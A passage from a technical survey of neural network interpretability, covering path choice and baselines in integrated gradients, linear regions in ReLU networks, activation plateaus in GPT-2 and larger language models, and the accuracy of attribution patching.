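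The symmetry step fails for a simpler reason, which is that the axiom applies only when two coordinates are equal at a and equal at b, as *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) notes. A method can satisfy it by using the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* rules out such methods with affine scale invariance, which requires the shares to stay the same when a coordinate changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Rescaling can turn any pair of inputs that differ in every coordinate into (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1), so the path between these two points determines the path between every such pair. Symmetry then forces the path between (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1) to be the diagonal.

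This singles out the straight line among monotone paths but not among averages of them. The Shapley–Shubik method, which raises the coordinates one at a time and averages over all possible orders, is also symmetric. For min(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole change to x₁ because it is always the smaller of the two, while Shapley–Shubik assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents, 100 to 1, while Shapley–Shubik divides it equally.

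The straight line doesn't always give a definite answer either. For max(x₁, x₂), the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink at x₁ = x₂, where the gradient is undefined. Software that computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ assigns s to x₁ and 1 − s to x₂, where s is the slope it uses for ReLU at zero, so the split depends only on that convention.

### Rotating the coordinates

*Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a different argument for the straight line. It applies to hidden layers, whose activations are vectors that we can describe using any set of axes. Suppose we rotate the axes so that one points from the baseline to the actual activation. Only the coordinate on that axis differs between the two, so the post requires it to receive the whole change and the others nothing.

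We can write x₁x₂ as (u² − v²)/2 using the coordinates u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes only u, and u and v do not interact, so u receives the whole change in the function on every path. The disagreement in the table therefore depends on the choice of coordinates as well as the choice of path.

Other functions give different shares on different paths. The post's proof sketch uses one like u·exp(−zv²), with z positive, which equals u on the straight line, where v is zero, and falls off on either side. On a monotone path that leaves the line and returns, the output drops as v moves away from zero and recovers as v comes back. By then u has grown, so the gain exceeds the loss and v gets a positive share, although it is zero at both ends. Only the straight line gives v a share of zero for every such function.

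The sketch starts from Friedman's theorem in its unrepaired form, so it also needs non-decreasing positivity. Its fifth requirement is persuasive for hidden layers but less so for inputs such as a patient's age and blood pressure, where a rotated coordinate would mix years with millimetres of mercury. One commenter on the post denied that an explanation needs completeness. Anyone who agrees has no reason to accept any of these proofs, although the identity for the total still holds.

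### Shares of a vector output

A hidden layer's activation has many entries, and computing a separate set of shares for each would be hard to read. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, define the integrated Jacobian of input coordinate i as the vector

jᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ(a + tδ) dt,

where g maps the input to the hidden activation. This is column i of the path-averaged Jacobian times the change in xᵢ. To reduce it to one number, they take its dot product with the total change in activation and divide by the squared length of that change. They call the result the projected Jacobian, pᵢ. It has the same form as the progress measure in the previous section.

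For g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂, x₁) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the integrated Jacobians are (½, 1) for x₁ and (½, 0) for x₂. They add up to the total change, (1, 1), and the projections are ¾ and ¼. Crabbé and colleagues prove both properties in a more general setting, where a weighted mixture of known examples reproduces the activation of a new input. If example c has weight wᶜ, then

Σ wᶜjᵢᶜ = h − h⁰ and Σ wᶜpᵢᶜ = 1,

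where the sums run over all examples and coordinates, h is the new input's activation and h⁰ is the baseline's. The projection drops any part of a contribution that is perpendicular to the total change, so a coordinate can move the activation a long way and still score zero.

The test of the projections used 100 images of handwritten digits, each represented as a mixture of 500 others. When only a few pixels were blackened in those 500 images, blackening the ones the projections scored highest damaged the mixtures more than blackening the ones integrated gradients scored highest. With more pixels, the two methods did equally well. This is only weak evidence for the projections, because integrated gradients scored the pixels for the network's output, while the test measured damage to the hidden activation.

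### Inputs the network never meets

A straight line between two photographs passes through double exposures, and a line from a black image passes through dim copies of the picture. For text, the line from zero to a prompt's embeddings passes through vectors that don't correspond to any words. Training does not ensure sensible outputs at such points, yet the integral includes the network's derivatives there. The total is still correct, but the shares can reflect how the network responds to inputs it would never receive.

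In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) observed this in Llama 3.2. They integrated the gradient of a word's logit from all-zero embeddings to a real prompt. When the embeddings were about 1% of their full size, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. They attribute this to the attention sink, the tendency of transformers to attend to the start of the text regardless of its content. These gradients dominated the integral and hid the word "Columbia", which the gradient at the real prompt had identified as the reason for predicting "liberal".

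They also compared integrated gradients with a single gradient, taken at the prompt and multiplied by the input, using six language models and two datasets. The test replaces the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measures the change in the log probability of the correct next token, so a more negative score is better. The single gradient did clearly better in six of the twelve comparisons and integrated gradients in one. In the other five, the two methods scored within 0.01 of each other. The largest gap was for Gemma 3 1B on a test of long passages, where the single gradient scored −1.56 and integrated gradients scored −0.69.

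Part of this gap may come from the test, which zeroes at most a fifth of the tokens and so stays much closer to the real prompt than a path that starts with all of them at zero. Liu and colleagues also used only 20 points along the path, which may be too few given how sharply the gradient changes near zero. Even so, an exact total doesn't guarantee a useful ranking of the tokens.

### Do curved paths help?

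Some methods keep the path close to real data. Manifold Integrated Gradients, from 2024, follows a curve through the images that a generative model can produce. It requires both the generative model and a classifier retrained on that model's images. Its path doesn't depend on the classifier's derivatives. Enhanced Integrated Gradients, from 2020, instead steps from one data point to a nearby one.

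In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) use the network itself to determine the path. Their motivating example is a small classifier that separates two crescents of points and whose output is nearly flat except at the boundary. Points deep inside one crescent have almost the same output, but integrated gradients gives some of them a large positive share for one coordinate and a large negative share for the other, depending on where the line meets the boundary. Their method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, defines the length of a path by how much the output changes along it and searches for the shortest path.

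For a single output, this length is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along the path. Any path on which the output only rises is therefore as short as possible. In the table for x₁x₂, the straight line and both axis-by-axis routes have length 1 but give three different sets of shares, so the criterion doesn't determine which path to use. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that the shortest path isn't unique where the network is flat, but these ties occur where the function isn't flat.

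They also propose an axiom that rules out cancellation by requiring the absolute values of the shares to add up to the absolute change in output. They state a theorem that a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is the shortest. The linear function 2x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), every path gives the shares 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by 1. The second coordinate lowers the output, so an accurate explanation has to include some cancellation.

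The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On 100 photographs, Salek and Enguehard masked the highest-scoring pixels and measured the fall in the predicted probability. Geodesic Integrated Gradients scored 0.27, compared with 0.21 for both integrated gradients and the gradient times the input, and 0.16 for a random ranking. They report no confidence intervals, and the method took about 14 minutes per image instead of one second. The gain may well be real, but it isn't evidence for shortest paths, because for images the method replaces the search for a shortest path with a rule of thumb that balances staying close to the straight line against avoiding steep regions.

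On the two crescents, staying close to the data didn't help. Enhanced Integrated Gradients scored 0.470 on the study's measure, slightly below the straight line's 0.487. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which first moves the coordinates with the smallest partial derivatives, scored 0.361. The version of the study's own method that searches through sampled points scored 0.531, just ahead of the 0.520 from covering up one coordinate at a time.

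A newer method, *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), bases the path on the network's predictions. It starts at the image and changes it step by step so that the predicted probabilities move along a shortest curve towards equal probability for every class. Martino and Tschiatschek compared it with ten other methods on six image classifiers. One test restores pixels to a blurred image in order of their shares and records how quickly the predicted probability recovers. On ResNet-18, FRInGe scored 0.492 and integrated gradients 0.415, but a method whose path gradually sharpens a blurred image scored 0.563. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that this blur path may benefit because the test also uses blurring. When the score also accounted for the size of the shares, FRInGe led with 0.597, against 0.577 for the blur path and 0.443 for integrated gradients.

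FRInGe also penalises speckled changes to the image, and without that penalty its scores on these tests were worse. Some of its advantage therefore comes from smoothness rather than from the geometry of predictions. The same study provides some independent support for Geodesic Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.135 on ResNet-18 in a test that removes pixels, compared with 0.178 for integrated gradients (lower is better).

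All of these tests use masked, blurred or zeroed inputs, which are as unlike the network's training data as the points on a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they couldn't find a test that separates a bad explanation from a network behaving oddly on altered data. The results suggest that some curved paths produce better pixel rankings than the straight line, but they don't identify a correct path.

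Other methods divide each step's output change differently. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a general scheme that divides this change among the coordinates using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. One existing method makes the weights proportional to the squared partial derivatives. For 2x₁ − x₂ this gives 0.8 and 0.2, which add up correctly without cancellation, but the second coordinate is now credited with part of the output's increase even though it reduced that increase.

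### Choosing the starting point

Changing the baseline usually changes the total as well as the shares. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image or a zero embedding, so that the shares divide up the output itself. Baselines with the same output can still give different shares. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the baselines (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) all have an output of zero, but the straight-line path gives the shares (½, ½), (0, 1) and (−½, 1½) respectively.

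With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the image doesn't change along the line, so its share is zero even if the network recognises a blackbird by its colour, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. One remedy is to average over many baselines, such as training images. The shares then add up to the output minus the average output of the baselines. This avoids dependence on one arbitrary image, but the shares still depend on which baselines are chosen.

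The shares can also be averaged over baselines on the line itself. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that this is the same as a single integral that gives more weight to points near the input. But the shares then no longer add up to the full change in output. For x₁x₂ with evenly spread baselines, each share is ⅓, and the missing ⅓ is the average output along the line.

FRInGe searches for a baseline input for which the network predicts every class with equal probability. This gives "no information" a precise meaning, but the search may stop before reaching such an input, and the shares then explain the difference from the point where it stopped. Apollo Research found no principled choice of baseline for hidden layers. Even with the average activation, which seems a natural baseline, shares computed layer by layer are inconsistent with each other, because passing one layer's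 average through the next layer doesn't usually give the next layer's average.

When the question is why the network treats two particular inputs differently, both endpoints are given, and only the path between them has to be chosen. In activation patching, for example, the baseline is the activation that the patch replaces.

### Findings that hold on every path

The linearisation error doesn't depend on the path. Integrating the constant matrix J(a) along any path from a to b gives J(a)δ, so on every path

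∫₀¹ [J(γ(t)) − J(a)] γ′(t) dt = f(b) − f(a) − J(a)δ.

If the right-hand side isn't zero, the Jacobian must change somewhere on every path between the two inputs, including paths that pass only through realistic inputs. So if a and b are realistic, a large error isn't just an artifact of strange inputs on the straight line between them. The same is true of the relative error and the cosine from the previous section.

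The choice of path affects where the error builds up, how it is divided among the coordinates, and how large the mean deviation is. For x₁x₂, the mean deviation is 1 on the straight line and 9 on the detour, where the output rises to 5 and then falls again.

A finding that the network is linear along the straight line also applies only to that line. The function (x₁ − x₂)² and its gradient are zero everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the linear estimate is exact there, and both coordinates get a share of zero. If x₁ changes before x₂, the output rises to 1 and then returns to 0, so x₁ gets a share of 1 and x₂ gets −1. Computing the shares on a few different paths shows how much they depend on the path. The explanation is most reliable for the coordinates whose shares barely change.

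## How far from an input does its Jacobian stay accurate?

For a fixed starting input a, the linearisation error is zero at a and usually grows as b moves away, at a rate that depends on the network and the direction. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is exact up to some distance and then jumps. An algorithm can find every point on a line where this happens. Language models change more smoothly, but their outputs often barely respond to a change in an activation until the change reaches a certain size.

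### Linear regions and the distance to their borders

As long as no neuron in a ReLU network switches on or off, the network is one fixed linear function plus a constant. Inputs that switch on the same neurons form a linear region. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that every such region is convex and has flat borders. Inside a region, the value zⱼ that enters neuron j's ReLU is a linear function of the network's input, so each neuron confines the region to one side of a flat surface.

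A convex region that contains both a and b also contains the line between them, so if the same neurons are on at a and at b, the linear estimate is exact. Checking this takes two forward passes and no derivatives.

The distance from a to the nearest border is

r = the minimum over all neurons j of |zⱼ(a)| / |∇zⱼ(a)|,

because zⱼ must change by |zⱼ(a)| to reach zero and can change by at most |∇zⱼ(a)| per unit of distance. One forward pass gives every zⱼ. The gradients take more work, and Lee and colleagues obtain them by running the network on about as many modified inputs as there are input coordinates, in parallel. In the small network at (2, 1), the two neurons have the values 3 and 1, and both gradients have length √2. The distances are therefore 2.12 and 0.71, and r is 0.71. This is the distance in the least favourable direction. If only x₂ rises, the border is 1 away, and if x₁ and x₂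 rise together, neither neuron ever switches off and the Jacobian stays exact at any distance.

A ReLU network is exactly linear within some radius r of almost every input, but r can be too small to be useful. It is a minimum over all neurons, and in a large network some neuron is likely to be close to switching. For example, suppose a function is zero at x = 0 and its slope alternates between 1 and −1 every 0.01. The linear estimate from x = 0 is exact up to x = 0.01, but at x = 1 the estimate is 1, while the function never exceeds 0.01.

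But a small r doesn't always mean a poor estimate. When neuron j switches, the Jacobian changes by the product of ∇zⱼ and the derivatives of the outputs with respect to that neuron. Those derivatives don't enter into r, so a neuron that hardly affects the output can still determine r. For x + 0.001·ReLU(x − 0.01), the border is 0.01 from x = 0, but the linear estimate made at x = 0 is never off by more than 0.1%.

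The radius also matters for explanations that simplify the network first. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) keep only the neurons that contribute most to an output. They prove that the remaining pathway is linear within a ball around the input, and use the pathway's gradient as the explanation. The size of the ball determines how much this gradient reveals about larger changes to the input.

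Training can enlarge the linear regions. Lee and colleagues propose adding a term to the training objective that rewards distance from the nearest border. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) rewards distance from several of the nearest borders and from the boundary between classes, since it is easier to prove that small changes to an input won't alter the prediction when the input lies inside a large linear region.

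### Cutting a line into its linear pieces

To measure the error between two inputs, we need all the borders on the line between them, not just the nearest one. Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* introduced ExactLine, an algorithm that finds these borders layer by layer. On the line a + tδ, the value entering a first-layer neuron changes at a constant rate. If it is p at a and q at b, it reaches zero at t = p/(p − q). The algorithm computes this t for every neuron, discards any outside 0 to 1, and sorts the rest, which cut the line into pieces. The layer is linear on each piece, so it maps the piece to another straight segment. The algorithm then repeats the procedure on each segment in the next layer. For layers that take a maximum, it cuts the line wherever a different entry becomes the largest.

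In the small network, the first neuron's value goes from 3 to 6 between (2, 1) and (2, 4), which gives t = −1, outside the range. The second neuron's value goes from 1 to −2, which gives t = ⅓. The line therefore has two pieces, as in the earlier calculation.

Because the Jacobian is constant on each piece, the path integral becomes a finite sum. With cuts at 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < tₙ = 1,

f(b) − f(a) = Σₖ (tₖ − tₖ₋₁) Jₖδ,

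where Jₖ is the Jacobian at any point inside piece k. The cuts must include every switch, even one that leaves the output's slope along the line unchanged, because it can still alter the shares of individual coordinates. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers. But most neurons don't switch on a given line, and the algorithm often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

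Sotoudeh and Thakur used these exact sums to check how integrated gradients performed in practice. They tested three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a black image as the baseline. For each test image, they followed the usual stopping rule, taking enough left-endpoint steps for the shares to add up approximately to the output change, and compared these shares with the exact ones. They also counted how many gradients each sampling rule needed to get consistently within 5% of the exact shares, excluding cases that needed more than 1,000.

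| Network | Mean error under the usual stopping rule | Gradients for the exact sum | Left endpoint, within 5% | Right endpoint, within 5% | Trapezoid, within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The errors of 24% to 45% confirm that shares can be wrong even when their sum is nearly right. In the large network, the average linear piece covers 1/14,065 of the path, but 269 gradients are enough to get within 5%, even though each step crosses about 50 borders between pieces. Most crossings must either change the gradient very little or cause changes that cancel out over a step. These networks were small by 2019 standards, and the counts don't carry over to current models, but they show why the size of a linear region is a poor guide to the accuracy of the linear estimate.

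Sampling can still miss important behavior. In a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, sampling missed a stretch of "strong left" advice that ExactLine found within a longer stretch of "weak left".

Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested a well-known explanation of adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. According to this explanation, the network is close to linear between the original image and the altered one. Using ExactLine, they found many linear pieces between the two images, and more per unit of distance than in a random direction. The gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250% on average. This figure compares whole gradients, but the linear estimate uses only the gradient's product with δ, so the figure doesn't measure how well the estimate predicted the size of the effect. The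 gradient at the original image was still good enough to find a change that fooled the classifier.

Networks trained to resist such attacks had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance. The range over which a Jacobian is exact therefore depends partly on training and can differ between two networks with the same architecture.

### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Language models usually have smooth activation functions, so they have no exactly linear regions where the Jacobian stays constant. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) measured how far one can move an activation in GPT-2 small before the model's predictions change. They ran the model on 10-token passages of web text and, early in the model, moved the last token's residual-stream vector. They measured the effect as either the KL divergence between the original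 and new predictions or the distance between the original and new activations in a late layer.

Heimersheim and Mendel started either from a real activation or from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. When they started from a random vector, the predictions began to change at once. When they rotated a real activation while keeping its length fixed, the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. This flat stretch is an activation plateau. They had expected it because a model that stores more features than it has dimensions needs to suppress the interference between them. They acknowledged that the explanation might be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on unusual activations.

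Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured where the plateau ends. They moved 1,000 real activations in a straight line, in steps of 0.5, toward either another real activation or a random vector, and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest. Toward another real activation, this was step 41.11 on average, a distance of about 20.6, which is roughly halfway to the target given the mean distance of about 40. Toward a random vector, it was step 52.49, a distance of about 26.2.

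On the plateau, the distance between the original and new final activations grew slowly and in proportion to the size of the change, as it would if the Jacobian were constant and had small entries. The Jacobian at the real activation therefore seems to be accurate on the plateau and to become inaccurate at its edge.

### The correction of the sensitive-direction experiments

The steepest change came earlier on paths toward real activations than on random ones. This seemed to support another prediction by Heimersheim and Mendel, that a model is more sensitive to changes along its own features. The difference between two real activations should consist of such features, while a random direction spreads the change over many of them. Heimersheim and Mendel had also found that real directions left the plateau sooner than random ones.

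Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from activation x towards a target y means moving along y − x, which partly removes x, and removing an activation has a large effect whatever the target is. They introduced directions that don't involve x, such as the difference between two other real activations or between two random vectors with realistic covariance. Daniel Lee's 2024 post describes tests on about 2 million tokens, with changes at layer 6 of up to 101 in length. The mean distance between real activations was 81.6. The difference in effect between the new real and random directions was minimal. Directions drawn uniformly at random, without realistic covariance, had much less effect than either.

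Heimersheim later added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in the result on directions. The numbers from Giglemiani and colleagues have the same weakness, since their directions also point from x to a target. The plateau doesn't depend on this comparison. But Lee and Heimersheim averaged the effect over all tokens, which blurs the shape of individual curves, so their experiments are better suited to comparing directions than to locating the edge of a plateau.

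*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) measured the slope of GPT-2's prediction loss at the starting point. From layer 3 onwards, the slope was clearly steeper along differences between real activations than along random directions, even those with realistic covariance. This doesn't contradict the corrected result, because directions can differ in slope at one point without differing in average effect over a long distance.

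Olmo and colleagues also added random vectors of various sizes to activations and compared the gradient's estimate of the change in loss with the actual change. The two generally agreed better for small vectors and in later layers. Olmo and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which compares only the order of the changes in loss, not their sizes.

### Plateaus in larger models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for plateaus in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts, moved the first prompt's last-token activation towards the second's through 50 evenly spaced points, and measured how far the final activation moved from its starting value. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" replacing "very", this distance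 in Qwen2-0.5B stayed flat, jumped, then stayed flat again. When the prompts differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", it grew almost linearly. Linear growth is consistent with a constant Jacobian but doesn't prove one, because the final activation could change direction while its distance from the start grows steadily.

On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Untrained models had nearly straight curves. Janiak and colleagues also counted how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign along the way, as a rough lower bound on the number of linear-region borders. They found hundreds or thousands of sign changes but typically only one jump in the output. As in the image classifiers, border crossings matter only when they add up to a large change in the Jacobian.

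Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, measured Jacobians along such a path in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus were flatter and the jump sharper when more layers lay between the change and the measurement. The plateaus disappeared when they held the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons (the part of each layer that processes every token position separately) at their average over the path, but doing the same with the attention outputs had little effect. The Jacobians of the perceptrons were largest at the jump, which directly links the change in output to a change in the derivative. They measured the size of the whole Jacobian, and they note that its product with the direction of travel, the quantity in the path integral, might describe the change better.

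Part of the flatness may come from later layers shrinking any added perturbation. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that when vectors were injected into a model's residual stream, their effect along the injected direction decayed exponentially over the following layers.

The largest of these studies is Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, which covers six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It reports plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations towards pairs of directions and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the response passed a threshold. If u and v are the components of a change along the two directions, each divided by the size at which that direction alone reaches the threshold, the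 edge of the plateau fits the curve

|u|ᵖ + |v|ᵖ = 1.

A single Jacobian gives p = 2 if the two directions produce perpendicular changes in the output, because the squared length of the combined change is then a weighted sum of squares. Random directions had a mean p of 2.03. Directions that capture a concept, such as the average difference between activations for "He ran home" and "She ran home", had a mean of 2.42 and a median of 2.30. At p = 2.3, the distance to the threshold is about 5% longer along an equal mixture of two concepts than along either concept alone. The effect is small, but it appeared in all six models and with several measures of the response.

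The plateau matters more than the exponent for the accuracy of a Jacobian, since a constant Jacobian predicts a response proportional to the change at every distance. The exponent shows that the departure from linearity depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction that protects individual features, but they also consider other explanations, such as a general robustness learned in training or a mechanism that pulls unusual activations back towards typical ones.

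### A Jacobian taken on a plateau

The function g(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−20(t − ½))) has a plateau and a step. It rises by almost exactly 1 between t = 0 and t = 1, and nearly all of the rise is around t = ½. The slope at t = 0 is 0.0009, so a linear estimate of the total rise based on that slope misses 99.9% of it. The slope at t = ½ is 5, which makes the estimate five times too large.

As with tanh, the curvature at the starting point doesn't show how large the error is. Half the second derivative at t = 0 is 0.009, which suggests an error of about 1% of the change, but the actual error is 99.9%. The midpoint rule recovers the change once its steps are short enough to resolve the jump, giving 0.71 with four steps and 0.99 with eight.

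An explanation based on the Jacobian at a real activation can therefore be right about small changes but seriously understate the effect of replacing the activation. Its ranking of components stays correct if every component's effect shrinks by the same factor on the plateau, but this is not guaranteed, because a component can have little effect on the plateau and still determine when the activation leaves it. Local gradients have the same limitation in steering, where researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *RealControlBench* (2026) derives the best steering direction from local gradients but still recommends testing a range of strengths, because higher-order effects become important as the strength increases.

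### The spread of Jacobians as a measure of nonlinearity

Another way to measure nonlinearity is to compute the Jacobian at many inputs and see how much it varies. A linear function has the same Jacobian everywhere, so any variation indicates nonlinearity. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to study networks that predict brain activity. These networks take an image model's 768-number description of a photograph and predict how each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, responds when a person sees the photograph in a scanner. An earlier method, *LinBridge* (2024), also collected one Jacobian per test image from such a network.

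Gao and colleagues compute the score, called Jacobian-based Nonlinearity Evaluation (JNE), for each voxel. They average the voxel's gradients over 1,000 test images, then measure each gradient's distance from this average by summing the absolute differences between entries. JNE is the standard deviation of these distances. In simulations with untrained networks, JNE was zero without activation functions and highest with activation functions in two places.

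JNE is the standard deviation of the distances, not their mean, so it can be zero for a nonlinear function. For |x|, with half the inputs at −1 and half at 1, the slopes are −1 and 1 and their average is 0. Both slopes are 1 away from the average, so the distances don't vary and JNE is zero. The mean distance, which the method also computes, is 1 and would have revealed the nonlinearity.

In the brain data, JNE was lowest in the primary visual cortex, higher in the intermediate areas and highest in the areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. This order matches the usual view of how the brain processes images. But a purely linear network predicted the responses about as well as the nonlinear one, and Gao and colleagues conclude from this that comparing predictions can't reveal nonlinearity. It is equally plausible that the nonlinearity wasn't needed to predict the responses, and that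 JNE partly measures how the network happened to fit them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that JNE depends on the network's architecture and the images, and that it mixes the brain's nonlinearity with that of blood flow, which is what the scanner measures.

Even a better measure of spread would ignore the order in which the Jacobians occur. Suppose one function has slope 0 from x = 0 to x = 1 and slope 2 from x = 1 to x = 2, while another alternates between slopes 0 and 2 every 0.01. Evenly spread inputs produce the same collection of slopes for both functions, so both get the same score. The linear estimate from x = 0 predicts no change for either function, which is exact up to x = 1 for the first but off by 1 at that point for the second. The spread also counts changes in the Jacobian that don't affect its product with the difference between the inputs.

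A low spread can be just as misleading, because the score uses Jacobians only at the chosen inputs. The function g above has the same small slope at t = 0 and t = 1, so the spread over these two inputs is zero, yet the output changes by almost 1 between them. Real activations in language models tend to lie on plateaus, so two activations could have similar Jacobians even when the output changes steeply between them.

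Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) found in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that the Jacobians of a single transformer layer are strongly correlated across different activations. They use this to plan steering with one fixed Jacobian per layer, and their method can correct some of the errors by comparing the actual activation with its target at every layer. But the result doesn't extend to the whole model. If each layer's Jacobian misjudged the size of a change by 3% in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 2.9 after the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Similar Jacobians within each layer are therefore compatible with the plateaus that Shinkle and Heimersheim saw build up over many layers.

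## How wrong are linear estimates of what parts of a language model do?

The size of the error depends on which part of the model a researcher changes and how much computation follows it. For changes just before the output, first-order estimates averaged over many prompts come within a few percent of the exact effect. Estimates for changes deeper inside the model, to an attention head's query or key, can miss nearly the whole effect. In one small model, estimates for individual connections explained only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects.

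### One backward pass instead of thousands of runs

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduces the method with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so the answer becomes "John". The output is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Attribution patching then takes four steps:

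1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save every activation.
3. Run a backward pass from the logit difference on the corrupted prompt, which gives the derivative of the output with respect to every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply the result by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

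The last step gives a linear estimate of the effect of replacing that component's activation with its clean value. One backward pass is enough for all components because every patch starts from the same corrupted run, and backpropagation computes the derivatives with respect to all the intermediate activations on its way to the input. By contrast, exact patching has to recompute the later layers for each patch because each one changes their activations differently.

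GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four runs, making it roughly 30,000 times faster. The speedup is even larger for single neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

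Activation patching runs the model with the new activation in place, so its result is exact and can be used to check both the linear estimate and a computed path integral.

In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and for most whole layers. They were bad for the residual stream, where replacing an entire vector is a large change, and for the first multilayer perceptron. Nanda suspects this perceptron extends the token embeddings, which are a discrete set of points, so there is little reason to expect the model to be linear between them.

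### The comparison by Syed, Rager and Conmy

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to edges, the connections between components. They scored each edge by multiplying the change in the upstream component's output by the gradient at the downstream component's input. They compared these scores with exact patching in a small attention-only model that completes Python docstrings. The R² was 0.27 and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that the estimates are about twice as large as the true effects.

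The slope alone doesn't support that conclusion. For ordinary least-squares lines, the slope for predicting the exact effects from the estimates times the slope for predicting the estimates from the exact effects equals R². The second slope is therefore 0.27/0.531, or 0.51, and by the same reasoning the estimates would be half as large as they should be. The estimates and the exact effects have almost the same spread, and both slopes are low because the points are so scattered.

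Following individual edges gives better evidence. Syed and colleagues moved an edge's activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and recorded the output. For the edge with the largest estimate, the curve was concave, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. The linear estimate is too high because it extends the steep initial slope over the whole distance. The same happens with tanh between 0 and 2, where the estimate from the starting slope is about twice the exact change. On an activation plateau, where the slope starts small and grows, the estimate is too low.

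The other outlying edges had the same concave shape. Some of this is expected in any such comparison, because the edges with the largest estimates are disproportionately ones whose effects the method overestimated.

Even with errors of this size, the scores were useful for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. Syed and colleagues kept the highest-scoring edges and compared them with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. Edge attribution patching did better overall than ACDC, an automated method that uses exact patching, although ACDC did better on one task. Scores that are off by a factor of two can still be used to find a circuit because they only have to separate the edges that matter from those that don't. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are also imperfect.

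### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues studied which components attribution patching misses. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and ranked components by both exact and estimated effect. An overestimate does little harm here, since one patched run is enough to detect it. An underestimate is more of a problem, because nobody will check a component whose estimate is close to zero.

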